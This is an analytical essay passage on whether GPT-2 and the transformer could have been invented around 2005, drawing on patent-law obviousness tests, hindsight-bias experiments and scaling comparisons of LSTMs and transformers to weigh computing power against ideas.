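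If a recipe needs five improvements and each depends on the one before, finding them by testing 50 candidates at once takes about 23 rounds on average. Even with unlimited machines, it would take five rounds. The final run has to wait for this search, and often for a few medium-sized runs that check whether the recipe still works as the model grows. People also need time to understand a surprising result and think of something better to try, and a larger computer budget can't shorten that time much.

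### GPT-2 with a search included

BlueGene/L would have needed about 165 days for GPT-2's final run at a quarter of its benchmark speed. To include a search, divide this by the share of all research computing that goes to final runs. Denain and Wu's highest and lowest estimates of that share are 22.6% for MiniMax and 9.6% for OpenAI:

165 ÷ 0.226 = 730 days, or 2.0 years,

165 ÷ 0.096 = 1,719 days, or 4.7 years.

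On the earlier assumptions about the machine's price and electricity, the project would have cost roughly $40–100 million and used the whole machine throughout. In the model, this would cover 200 tests of 2.8 to 7.8 days each, followed by the final run. Even the longer project, started in late 2005, would have ended in 2010, nine years before GPT-2's release.

These figures show how the calculation works, but they are weak evidence about 2005. Like the other recorded search costs, the shares come from teams that already had the transformer, and they also include research on other models. MiniMax may also have had help that was unavailable in 2005. Denain and Wu note Anthropic's report that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models.

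The share of spending that goes to final runs also depends partly on business decisions. A company that doubles its research budget because a competitor has done so will devote a smaller share to final runs, although the recipe is no harder to find. Dividing by a fixed share also assumes that the search grows in proportion to the final run. If GPT-2's final run had taken 413 days, as the estimate by Sevilla and colleagues implies, the same shares would give 5.0 to 11.8 years, even though a longer final run doesn't necessarily mean more ideas fail.

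For a team in 2005, p is harder to estimate than any of these costs because it depends on which methods the researchers would have thought worth testing. If nobody would have proposed anything like a transformer, the team would not have found one however many tests it ran.

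## Reconstructing what researchers at the time would have tried

Patent examiners have to answer a similar question. An invention can be patented only if it would not have been obvious to people in its field beforehand, and examiners judge this after reading the inventor's explanation of how it works. Courts have worried for more than a century that reading the explanation makes the invention look easier than it was, and some of their methods also apply to claims about AI breakthroughs.

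### Could and would

The European Patent Office uses what lawyers call the could-would test. An examiner picks the earlier technology that comes closest to the invention and states the problem the invention solves. The examiner then asks whether a skilled person starting from that technology and facing that problem would have arrived at the invention. The answer is yes only if something already known would have given that person a reason to make this particular change and to expect an improvement from it, not merely if the person could have made it.

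Researchers could perhaps have found GPT-2's recipe with the money and machines of 2005. But arguing that somebody would have found it requires pointing to something in 2005 that would have led them to try it.

The wording of a problem can reveal its solution. *Not So Obvious after All* (Lunney and Johnson, 2012), a history and critique of the obviousness rule in US patent law, quotes an appeals court's warning that defining a problem in terms of its solution is a sign of hindsight. The question "How can a network let each word in a passage draw directly on every other word?" nearly describes the transformer. A researcher in 2005 would more likely have asked how to predict the next word more accurately, and that question had many possible answers.

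In 1966, an American judge named Rich suggested picturing the inventor in a workshop with all the earlier inventions hanging on the walls. Lunney and Johnson add that the unhelpful ones have to hang there too. If the walls hold only the ones that turned out to be useful, connecting them looks trivial. Someone who lists five papers from before 2005 that pointed towards GPT-2 should also count the papers that pointed in other directions and looked equally promising at the time.

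### When others tried and failed

American courts also look at what other people did. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a long-felt but unsolved need, the failure of others and commercial success can all help a judge resist hindsight. An appeals court had used similar reasoning in 1897, when it upheld a patent on a sewing machine improvement that seemed very simple by then. It did so because a great many skilled mechanics had worked on such machines for 20 years without thinking of the improvement, which manufacturers adopted widely once it existed.

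The mechanics' failure was good evidence because they had all the tools they needed, which AI researchers often didn't. If nobody trained a large language model in 2005, the idea may have been hard to think of, or people may have thought of it and lacked the computing power. So other researchers' failure is evidence that an advance was limited by ideas only if they had adequate machines and data and were working on the same problem. Even then it isn't conclusive. Lunney and Johnson mention a patent that the Supreme Court struck down in 1920, although an appeals court had upheld it partly because nobody had made the invention before.

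Warning against hindsight doesn't prevent it. Graham had rearranged the parts of a plough so that it broke less often, though nobody at the time knew all the reasons why this worked. His lawyer later argued that the new arrangement let the plough's shank flex along its whole length. The Supreme Court replied that a person of ordinary skill would have seen the arrangement immediately, "given the fact" that more flex was useful. As Lunney and Johnson point out, the Court had credited this person with an insight that came from Graham's own invention, in the same opinion that warned against doing so.

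Courts have also overcorrected. The Federal Circuit, which has heard patent appeals since 1982, came to require proof that earlier work had taught, suggested or motivated a combination of known parts before the combination could be ruled obvious. According to the *Harvard Law Review* article *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the rule was largely meant to combat hindsight bias, but it raised the concern that too many patents were getting through. Lunney and Johnson found that when patent holders sued and lost, obviousness was the reason in about 65% of cases between the 1940s and 1982, under 15% between 1984 and 2001, and under 5% in 2005. They attribute the fall partly to fear of hindsight. The Supreme Court rejected the rigid version of the rule in its 2007 *KSR v. Teleflex* decision, and the share then rose to nearly 20%.

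An equivalent rule for AI would reject any claim that a method could have come earlier unless a paper from the time had proposed the finished method. That would be too strict, because researchers often try combinations that no paper has suggested.

### How far knowing the solution changes the judgment

Mandel's *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006) tested how hindsight affects patent decisions. According to Lunney and Johnson, law students read about a page on a problem and the existing technology, and some also read the real solution. One problem was how to teach baseball pitching without individual lessons, which the inventor had solved by marking finger positions on the ball. The other was how to give a fishing lure a salty taste, and the solution was to mix salt into the plastic.

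| | Called it obvious without the solution | Called it obvious with the solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseball | 24% | 76% |
| Fishing lure | 23% | 59% |

These gaps are several times larger than the roughly ten-point gaps in Fischhoff's experiments. One likely reason is that Fischhoff told his students only which outcome had occurred, while Mandel's students learned how to solve the problem. These larger gaps therefore reflect both hindsight bias and recipe knowledge.

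Lunney and Johnson also object that Mandel asked the two groups different questions, one about whether "a" solution would be obvious and the other about whether "this" solution was. They add that a page of background gives a law student little to judge by except the solution itself, whereas a real trial would include evidence about approaches that failed. They also argue that a difference between two groups shows a bias only if one knows which group is closer to the truth.

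They ran their own version with a toothbrush that had to be cheap, clean between the teeth as well as floss does, and clean behind them as well as an ultrasonic brush does.

| What the students had before answering | Called it obvious |
| --- | --- |
| The problem | 48% |
| The problem and the real solution | 70% |
| The problem and four solutions, one of them real | 38% |
| The same, after writing down their own ideas | 58% |

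The last two rows show percentages for the real solution, which the students could not tell apart from the other three. Lunney and Johnson suggest that people without technical training overestimate how hard a problem is, and that working on it themselves corrects this. If so, hindsight might move an untrained judge's view closer to a skilled judge's.

The evidence for this is weak. There were about 50 students in each of the last two groups, and chance would produce a gap as large as the one between them about 7% of the time. The answers also depended heavily on the questionnaire. In the third group, 90% called the first solution on the list obvious, and only 6% said the same of the last. Among those who had written down their own ideas, these figures were 56% and 48%. But the objection is reasonable and applies to AI. Someone who can't follow AI papers from 2005 may find them all equally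 baffling, and wrongly conclude that no expert could have told which were promising.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. According to 271 Patent Blog (2006), judges were as prone to hindsight bias as jurors, and patent examiners only slightly less so. Tan (2022) looked at real patent applications, including cases in which examiners withdrew an obviousness rejection after the applicant objected. The results support the surprising prediction that examiners are more likely to overestimate obviousness when inventors move into areas they know less well. If the same holds in AI, outsiders' discoveries may be more likely to look too easy afterwards.

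### Questions to ask about an AI advance

The patent tests suggest five questions for anyone judging an early-invention claim:

1. What problem did researchers think they were solving, in the words they used at the time?
2. Which existing method would they have started from?
3. What would have prompted them to make this change rather than another?
4. What improvement would they have expected, and would it have justified the cost?
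5. Who else was working on the problem with adequate machines, and what did they try?

For GPT-2 in 2005, the third and fourth questions are the most difficult. Language models already existed, but according to dynomight, researchers around 2000 didn't really know how to improve them, what a better one would cost, how long it would take to build or how good it would be. A laboratory director who asked for ten million dollars' worth of supercomputer time would have had little to justify the request.

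The patent-law test for obviousness is based on a person of ordinary skill, while a claim that a method could have been invented in 2005 can be true if a single exceptional researcher would have found it. A method can therefore be non-obvious in the legal sense and still have been possible to invent in 2005.

### What reduces hindsight bias

Telling people to avoid hindsight bias appears to do little. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) had 76 Stanford students listen to a half-hour recording with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. In winter, ice or debris could lodge under the bridge and cause a flood. An operator to prevent this would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

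One group of students heard the evidence presented as a planning meeting, before any flood. Two other groups heard nearly the same evidence presented as a trial, after a flood had damaged a bakery, and had to decide whether the city had been negligent given what it knew beforehand. In one of the trials, the judge also reminded the students that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently.

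| Group | Would hire the operator, or found the city negligent |
| --- | --- |
| Before the flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| After the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| After the flood, with the warning | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The groups were too small to rule out that the warning helped. The results are compatible with a true reduction of 20 percentage points. But Mandel also found that jury instructions about hindsight made no difference, and Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier studies in which warnings, rewards for accuracy and appeals to try harder all failed. Conklin (2022), in *Mitigating Hindsight Bias*, quotes a 2002 study of auditors' liability that called the search for remedies largely unsuccessful.

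Making people write down reasons works better. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some estimated the probability of each without knowing the answer. Others learned that one diagnosis was correct and had to say what they would have estimated without knowing this. The bias was smaller when participants had to state reasons why the other diagnoses might have been right. Kamin and Rachlinski consider this a partial remedy and say that no known technique removes the bias completely. They suspect that their own instructions failed because the students only had to imagine other outcomes, not write them down.

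Someone judging the claim about GPT-2 can use the same procedure. Before deciding whether large neural language models were an obvious choice in 2005, they would write the best case for spending the same money on larger tables of word counts, hand-written grammars, or LSTMs trained for one narrow task. Each case should use only what people knew then. If the cases are easy to write and hard to refute, the winning approach was probably less obvious than it now seems.

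### Judges who do not know the answer

Another remedy is to ask for the judgment before revealing the solution. In *Patently Non-Obvious II*, Mandel tested the Federal Circuit's rule on mock jurors. According to 271 Patent Blog, jurors who received the rule showed the same hindsight bias as those who received no instruction. Mandel proposed instead splitting the decision into stages, so that jurors would consider the problem before learning about the invention.

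It's too late to do this for the transformer, because everyone qualified to judge it knows that it worked, but it's still possible for recent ideas whose results the judges haven't seen. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and AI systems pick the better of two research ideas from descriptions alone.

They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and labelled the method that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks as the winner. Both methods in a pair came from experiments in the same paper, so that differences between laboratories' set-ups would not decide the result. For the human test, they chose 45 pairs on five topics in language processing and recruited 25 researchers, five for each topic, 68% of whom had published on their topic. The researchers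 spent about nine minutes on each judgment.

| Judge | Correct on 45 pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned AI system | 64.4% |

Flipping a coin would give 50%. The figure for the best experts overstates their skill, because Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on the same pairs. With only 45 pairs, the majority's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, so experts may do somewhat better than chance. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, so they weren't answering at random. They shared expectations that turned out to be unreliable. According to Wen and colleagues, one of these was that the more mathematically complex method would win.

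An early-invention claim usually assumes that researchers would have recognised the right idea once they had it. These experts read full descriptions of both ideas and still couldn't reliably choose between them. Researchers in 2005 would also have had to think of the idea first. But conference papers mostly compare methods of similar merit, and a very large improvement might be easier to recognise. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computing, so whether earlier researchers could have seen it depends on how large an experiment they could run.

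The AI system was a version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained further on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a search engine for older papers. It was right on 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better. The trained system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%) involving unpublished ideas. Random guessing would do at least as well in about 8% of such tests, so this result is encouraging but not firm. A later project, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that small models with similar training can match or beat much larger ones at such comparisons, though so far only in language processing.

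Such a system could not use GPT-4.1 to judge the ideas of 2005, because the model was trained on text about what happened afterwards. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only pairs in which at least one idea appeared after June 2024, the model's knowledge cutoff, and by limiting the search engine to papers from before that date. A test for 2005 would need a model whose training data, including the example pairs, all came from before then. Researchers could ask it to rank the ideas of the day or to propose new ones.

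A success would be informative if no later text had entered the training data under a wrong date and the questions contained no hints. A failure would be harder to interpret, because there is less text from before 2005 and the model might simply be too weak. Wen and colleagues had this problem with GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ends in September 2021. The same extra training raised its accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that weaker reasoning and more limited knowledge of recent research both contributed, but their experiment can't separate the two causes.

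### Records from the time

Documents written before the advance can't contain hindsight about it, although the person choosing which ones to quote can still have plenty.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | Which methods people tried | They rarely report failures |
| Surveys and textbooks | What most of the field considered promising | They lag behind the best laboratories |
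| Rejected proposals and reviews | Which ideas somebody had, and why others refused to fund them | Authors who later proved right are more likely to publish theirs |
| Dated forecasts | What people expected, and how confidently | Forecasters may not be typical of the field |

Rejected proposals are especially useful because they can show whether researchers lacked the idea or the money. If three groups asked for funding to train a large language model in 2005 and reviewers rejected them all as too expensive, researchers had the idea and cost was the obstacle. If reviewers thought the approach was scientifically hopeless, cheaper computers alone might not have changed their minds. If nobody applied, either nobody had the idea or those who did expected to be rejected.

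MIT FutureTech quotes a 1990 review of thirty years of work on neural networks, in which Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that most researchers simulated their networks on ordinary computers, and that "speed limitations keep such networks relatively small". Both worked in the field and were writing long before GPT-2 could have influenced their view, so their remark is good evidence that researchers in 1990 felt limited by their computers.

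The remark is weaker evidence that larger networks would have succeeded. Widrow and Lehr don't say in that passage what a larger network could have done, and the training methods of 1990 might have failed at that size. Brown and Fogelson also quote the remark to support their argument that computing power was the main constraint. A fair reading would require collecting every obstacle that surveys from around 1990 mention, such as a lack of data or of a good theory, and counting how often speed comes first.

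Papers that seem to anticipate the advance need the same care. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias* (2007) discusses the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal stiffened in the cold. There had been warning signs about the seals, but preventing the accident without hindsight would have meant acting on every warning that looked as serious at the time, which would have cost far more than fixing the seals. The same problem arises with promising research ideas. Brown and Fogelson note that Claude Shannon had used statistics to predict English text by 1948 and that Jeffrey Elman proposed a neural network for predicting the next word in 1990. Following up Elman's proposal without hindsight would have meant funding everything else that looked equally promising in 1990.

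### Independent discovery

If several teams found an idea separately at about the same time, the idea could be found by then. This is some of the best evidence available because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what was obvious. Using it requires checking that the teams were independent and had not heard the same talk or read the same draft.

When several teams make the same discovery at about the same time, that is weaker evidence about whether it could have been made much earlier. Teams often converge because something they all needed has just become available, such as a faster chip or a new dataset. If three teams found an idea in 2017 after a long period in which nobody did, that might even suggest that the idea was out of reach in 2005.

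Nor does a single discovery mean that nobody else was close, because publication ends the race. Suppose that all other teams together would find an idea once every five years on average, and that half a year passes between the first team's discovery and its publication. The chance of a second, independent discovery in that half-year is

1 − e^(−0.5/5) = 9.5%.

So the first team would appear to have been alone about nine times in ten, even though others would have needed only five more years on average.

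The long wait before the discovery is also evidence. If teams had been finding ideas of this kind at the same rate since 2005, the chance that nobody would have found the transformer in the 12 years before 2017 is

e^(−12/5) = 9%.

The rate was probably lower in the early years, though the field may just have been unlucky. This reasoning is a numerical version of the courts' argument from the failure of others. It has the same weakness, since the rate may have been low either because the idea was difficult or because few people had the machines to test it.

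An idea can also be discovered long before anyone recognises its value. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but they had little influence until other botanists reached the same results in 1900. Backpropagation also had little influence at first. In such cases, people clearly could have had the idea earlier, and the dispute is about why they didn't use it.

### Knowing that it can be done

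Dynomight explains the delay with a story about the Romans, who never tried to cross the Atlantic because they had no reason to think it held anything worth having. If they had found a chest of gold after destroying Carthage in 146 BC, labelled as coming from Gold Island, somewhere in the middle of the ocean, they might well have learned to build better ships and gone to look for it. The label would have made an expensive search worthwhile, even though it gave no directions or advice on shipbuilding.

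A second thought experiment applies this to GPT-2. Civilisation collapses, and a thousand years later people have rebuilt the technology of 2005. All they remember about language models is that 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a statistical model on a huge amount of text and get something useful. Dynomight calls it debatable whether they would build one with the computers they have or wait another 13 years for faster ones, but thinks they would do it sooner than we did.

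That seems right, although the remembered sentence gives the survivors more than proof that machines can write passable text. It also includes the type of method, the training material and the budget. Without these details, they might spend decades on hand-written grammars.

An existence proof also changes when a team can sensibly give up. After many failures, a team may reasonably stop because its approach might be hopeless. If it knows that another group has succeeded with the same approach, it has good reason to continue. Knowing only that somebody succeeded helps less, since the team may still be using the wrong method.

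Dynomight contrasts language models with the Moon landing. When the United States committed to the landing in 1961, engineers already understood the physics, and everyone could see what success would mean. That justified a huge investment in a distant goal. Language model researchers had no such assurance, so each step had to look worthwhile on its own.

From this, dynomight concludes that a public demonstration of an AI system reveals more than its technical details do. Other developers produced reasoning models soon after OpenAI's o1, which fits that view. But details matter too, since pseudocode helped o3-mini a great deal in the speedrun experiments by Zhao and colleagues, even though all the agents knew that a faster program was possible.

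An existence proof doesn't necessarily make a particular solution look obvious. In the toothbrush experiment, students who knew that somebody had solved the problem, but not which of four solutions was the real one, were no more likely to call the solution obvious than students who knew only the problem. An existence proof mainly changes how much people are willing to put into the search, and nobody in 2005 had one for GPT-2.

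### A logical path written afterwards

Once a method exists, an expert can usually construct a series of sensible steps that leads to it. Gwern's *You Could've Invented Transformers* proposes a tutorial that would do this deliberately, to help students understand the design. Gwern calls the tutorial an imaginary history and says the real transformer came out of a huge amount of trial and error.

The imaginary history begins with n-grams, which predict the next word by counting which words have followed the last few. Counting fails for rare phrases, so the student next represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar words getting similar lists. A small neural network can then make predictions from these lists, as one did in 2003. The network takes only a few words as input, so the student slides it along the text. Distant words still can't affect each other easily, so the student lets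 every position influence every other, first with fixed weights and then with weights that depend on the words themselves.

The next step is the transformer's attention mechanism. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with every word's key to score how relevant each word is, then averages the values, weighted by those scores. Gwern calls this the trickiest step in the sequence, says it is not obvious how to reach it, and suggests that the tutorial may need to teach a cruder version first. After that, the student adds information about word order, runs several attention mechanisms side by side, and has nearly built a transformer.

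Some of these steps came after the transformer, which dates from 2017. Dynamic convolution, in which the weights depend on the words, dates from 2019, and MLP-Mixer, which has fixed weights between all positions, dates from 2021. The result feels inevitable because each step solves a problem left by the one before, but nobody could have invented the transformer by following these steps.

The story also shows only one choice at each step, though Gwern suggests a follow-up tutorial on some of the alternatives. If researchers had seen three equally sensible ways forward at each of eight steps, there would have been 3⁸ = 6,561 possible paths. That number overstates the difficulty, since several paths may lead to the same design and others to designs that work about as well. Even so, a team that could test only a few dozen options might have ended up with a quite different design.

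A reconstructed path can still help in judging an early-invention claim if each step is dated and its likely prompt identified. Researchers would already have had the steps that existed by the claimed year. They would have had to search for the others, and for any step that even a sympathetic teacher finds hard to motivate. Gwern also says that a small version of the transformer would not prepare students for what the design can do with billions of parameters and text from the whole internet. A team that had reached the right design in 2005 might therefore have tested it on a small network and seen little reason to continue.

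## Testing whether the idea would have shown its worth at small scale

A team with the right design for a language model in 2005 would have tried it on a small network first. The outcome would have depended on whether a small test could show that the design was promising. In the earlier example, one candidate in 200 works. If 10¹⁷ FLOP is enough to recognise the good one, BlueGene/L, running at 70 trillion FLOP per second, could have tested all 200 in just over three days. If each test has to be as large as GPT-2's final run, testing all 200 would have taken 90 years.

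The size of the smallest informative test (the fraction s in the model of the search) therefore often determines whether an advance was idea-limited or compute-limited. If small experiments are enough to show an idea's benefit, researchers had enough compute to find it long before they did, and the likely obstacle was that nobody thought of it or believed in it. If the benefit appears only at large scale, even someone who had the idea would have needed a large computer to see that it worked.

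### The case that computing power came first

Gwern's 2019 draft *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* describes a Catch-22. With the right techniques, existing supercomputers could have run impressive prototypes years earlier, and those prototypes would have justified more investment. But researchers could find the right techniques only by running many failed prototypes on the same supercomputers, and they had no success to justify the expense. This changed when computing became so cheap that they could run the failed prototypes with almost no funding.

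Gwern adds that small tests favour the wrong methods. When computers are weak and data is scarce, researchers get better results by building human knowledge into their programs, but methods that depend on this tend to improve least as computers become more powerful. A general method such as a neural network does worst at first, so it attracts little research, which makes it look even less promising. Gwern calls this an epistemic trap and concludes that no change to history would have brought deep learning forward by decades. Gwern says residual networks, which add shortcuts between layers, appeared in the 1980s but had no effect until researchers reinvented them in 2015.

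MIT FutureTech argues that algorithms and data both follow from computing power. Faster machines would have produced impressive results sooner, and these would have shown which directions were promising and attracted researchers and investors. Data depends on hardware too, since a web full of text requires a huge number of people with cheap computers.

Andrej Karpathy similarly argues that computing infrastructure and software have limited progress in deep learning for decades. His example is AlexNet, whose architecture and training method LeCun would easily have recognised in 1989. Karpathy is inclined to credit the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and who built the services that researchers used to collect and label AlexNet's training images.

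### The case that ideas came first

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in *What is artificial intelligence?* that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". McCarthy died in 2011, so he meant machines from 1981 at the latest.

In the interview *John McCarthy*, McCarthy imagined that AI might take 200 years to achieve, and said the hardest part of the textbook to write would then be explaining why people hadn't thought of it 200 years before. He pointed out that Leibniz invented binary numbers but not propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which Boole invented 150 years later. Boole in turn did not invent predicate calculus, which adds "all" and "some", although neither man needed a faster machine to take the next step.

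Machine learning has its own examples. The largest gain in Karpathy's rebuilt digit recogniser came from shifting the training images by a pixel, which the 1989 workstation could have done. Layer normalisation is another example. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) use the 2016 paper that introduced the method to calculate that an LSTM with it needed only about 60% as many training steps as one without. They note that demonstrating this didn't require better computers. When a method works on small problems and researchers with adequate machines don't use it, the simplest explanation is that they hadn't tried it or didn't believe in it.

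Gwern's account also gives some support to the view that breakthroughs could have come earlier. Gwern says the cost of a convincing demonstration fell steadily while hardly anyone took the projections seriously. If somebody could have afforded the demonstration in a given year but nobody paid for it, the obstacle that year was disbelief rather than the price of computing.

### How the transformer's advantage grows

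The two cases differ on how an idea's advantage changes with the amount of computing, which researchers can partly measure. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text. The LSTMs had between 1.6 million and 20.5 million parameters, and the transformers had up to 29 million. The transformers came in two versions, one with current components and one with components typical of 2017. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each design and recorded its lowest loss at each amount of computing.

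Some of the loss is unavoidable, because no model can predict text perfectly. Gundlach and colleagues set this part at 1.9. The rest fell with the computing used, C, measured in FLOP:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

2017-style transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Setting the two losses equal gives the number of times as much computing an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C FLOP:

G(C) = 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.328.

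| FLOP for the transformer | Computing the LSTM needs | Transformer's run on BlueGene/L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁶ | 14× | 2 minutes |
| 10¹⁷ | 29× | 24 minutes |
| 10¹⁸ | 63× | 4 hours |
| 10²¹ | 600× | 165 days |

The experiments reached roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the last two rows extend the curves beyond the measurements.

The advantage is already large in the first row. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, the curves give a loss of 4.78 for the LSTM and 4.20 for the transformer, so the transformer typically gave the correct token about 1.8 times the probability that the LSTM did. Somebody in 2005 who had both designs and good settings for each could have seen this in under an hour on BlueGene/L. A hundred ordinary PCs would have needed about 12 days per design, if each PC sustained a billion FLOP per second. So a small test can reveal an advantage even if that advantage depends strongly on scale.

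A small test could easily have missed the benefit of the Chinchilla rule for choosing model size. Researchers at DeepMind introduced the rule, named after their model, in 2022 to correct one that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2020. The Chinchilla rule increases model size and training text in equal proportion. According to a formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues, it saves only about 1% of the computing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but a factor of 1.9 at 10²¹ and a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²², their figure for a typical budget in 2023.

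Even here, computing power may not have been the only obstacle. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced the error in the 2020 rule to three causes: the models were small, the OpenAI team had left some parameters out of its count, and it had used a fixed warm-up period, during which the learning rate rises. More careful analysis might have caught the last two mistakes without larger runs.

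Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that all the changes they considered made training 3,360 times as efficient by 2023. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of this gain, measured on a log scale because the gains multiply. The total is very uncertain. It falls to 485 if the gap between the scaling exponents of LSTMs and transformers is 25% smaller, and rises to 35,860 if the gap is 25% larger, even with the curves fixed to the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning, since the team found little research on how to scale them.

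*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier concluded that changes in the exponents contributed very little. It relied on data from published models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments. Published models used more computing power every year, so a single method whose advantage grows with computing power can look like a steady series of new methods.

### How a poor first attempt hides a good idea

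The formula for G assumes that both designs are well tuned. The first people to try a transformer in 2005 would have had no well-tuned settings for it, and they would have been comparing it with methods that researchers had been improving for years.

A team in 2005 would also have lacked the Adam optimiser. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with a batch size above 128 using SGD, the simpler method that Adam often replaces, though they cite later work in which SGD came close to Adam with the right settings. The team could therefore have tried a transformer, seen the training fail and reasonably blamed the architecture.

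Suppose a first attempt needs h times as much computing as a well-tuned transformer. When the team trains it with C FLOP, it performs like a good transformer trained with C/h. It beats an LSTM on the same budget only if

G(C/h) > h.

| Handicap h | FLOP needed to beat the LSTM | Time on BlueGene/L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 9 minutes |
| 30 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 13 hours |
| 100 | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 69 days |
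| 300 | 3.6 × 10²² | 16 years |

Nobody has measured h for a team with 2005's knowledge, and all but the first row rest on extrapolation. But the table helps explain how two people can accept the same experiments and disagree about the conclusion. A team with a tenfold handicap could have discovered the transformer's worth with little compute, but with a hundredfold handicap the comparison would have taken more than two months on the world's fastest computer. In that case, the researchers would also have had to keep believing in the design while every smaller test counted against it.

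Forethought's 2026 reply to the study, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, makes the same point about the present, arguing that more computing makes such ideas easier to discover because even a bad version stands out. In its example, if nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026, an awful version might be only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times better, and researchers would still notice.

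Forethought also suspects that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much depends on scale. They treat mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but both studies find that the gain grows with computing power.

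### Advances that help small models

Sanderson and colleagues divide advances into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit at large scale. To test the distinction, they trained two sizes of a GPT-2-like model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps per run. They then changed one or more components and measured how many steps the new version needed to reach the same loss. A gain of 2 means it needed half as many steps, and a gain below 1 means it needed more.

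| Change | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A team that had only the smaller model would have kept rotary position embeddings, which encode word order, and FlashAttention, which computes attention faster. It would have dropped multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing keys and values, and sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

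These results support the distinction less firmly than they seem to. The gains from the supposedly compute-independent changes also varied with model size, and the combined gain fell by almost half. Some figures for the larger model conflict. With sparse attention, its loss was 3.418, lower than the unmodified model's 3.542, so it should have matched the unmodified model in fewer steps, but the reported gain is below 1. Two models that differ about twofold in size are also a narrow basis for predicting results at a thousand times the scale.

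Sanderson and colleagues point out that "compute-dependent" describes where an advance brings its largest benefit, and that researchers may first discover such an advance in small experiments. A benefit at large scale therefore does not prove that the discovery needed a large computer.

Experiments on small models can also show the benefit of better training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. BlueGene/L could have performed 10¹⁹ FLOP in 40 hours, so experiments of this size were possible in 2005. But the 2025 collection came from a crawl of the whole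 web, and its makers trained a separate program to select the useful pages.

Patel and Han warn that their experiment misses gains that appear only in larger models, and that small models may benefit more from clean text. Forethought cites a paper that claims filtering the text helps in small training runs but does harm in large enough ones. A small experiment can therefore lead researchers to adopt a method that fails at larger scale, or to reject one that would have worked. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that better data and a handful of scale-dependent changes may both explain much of what people have called algorithmic progress.

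### How much computing the inventors used

Another approach is to look up how much computing researchers used to develop a method. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 methods used in two open language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, he added up the computing for the experiments in the paper that introduced it. Nine used a negligible amount. About half would have been possible with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2.

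The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 4% of the rounded figure for GPT-2's final run. BlueGene/L could have done them in about a week, the experiments for AdamW in three days, and those for byte-pair encoding, a common way to split text into tokens, in a day and a half.

Barnett's hardware figures support the opposing view. The transformer's inventors trained their models on one machine with eight chips and a combined peak speed of 85 trillion FLOP per second, close to the Linpack speed of the second-fastest supercomputer of November 2005. By 2017, a research group could use a single machine for work that would have needed one of the world's two fastest computers 12 years earlier. Many more groups could then try their own ideas and continue after failures, the change Gwern considers decisive.

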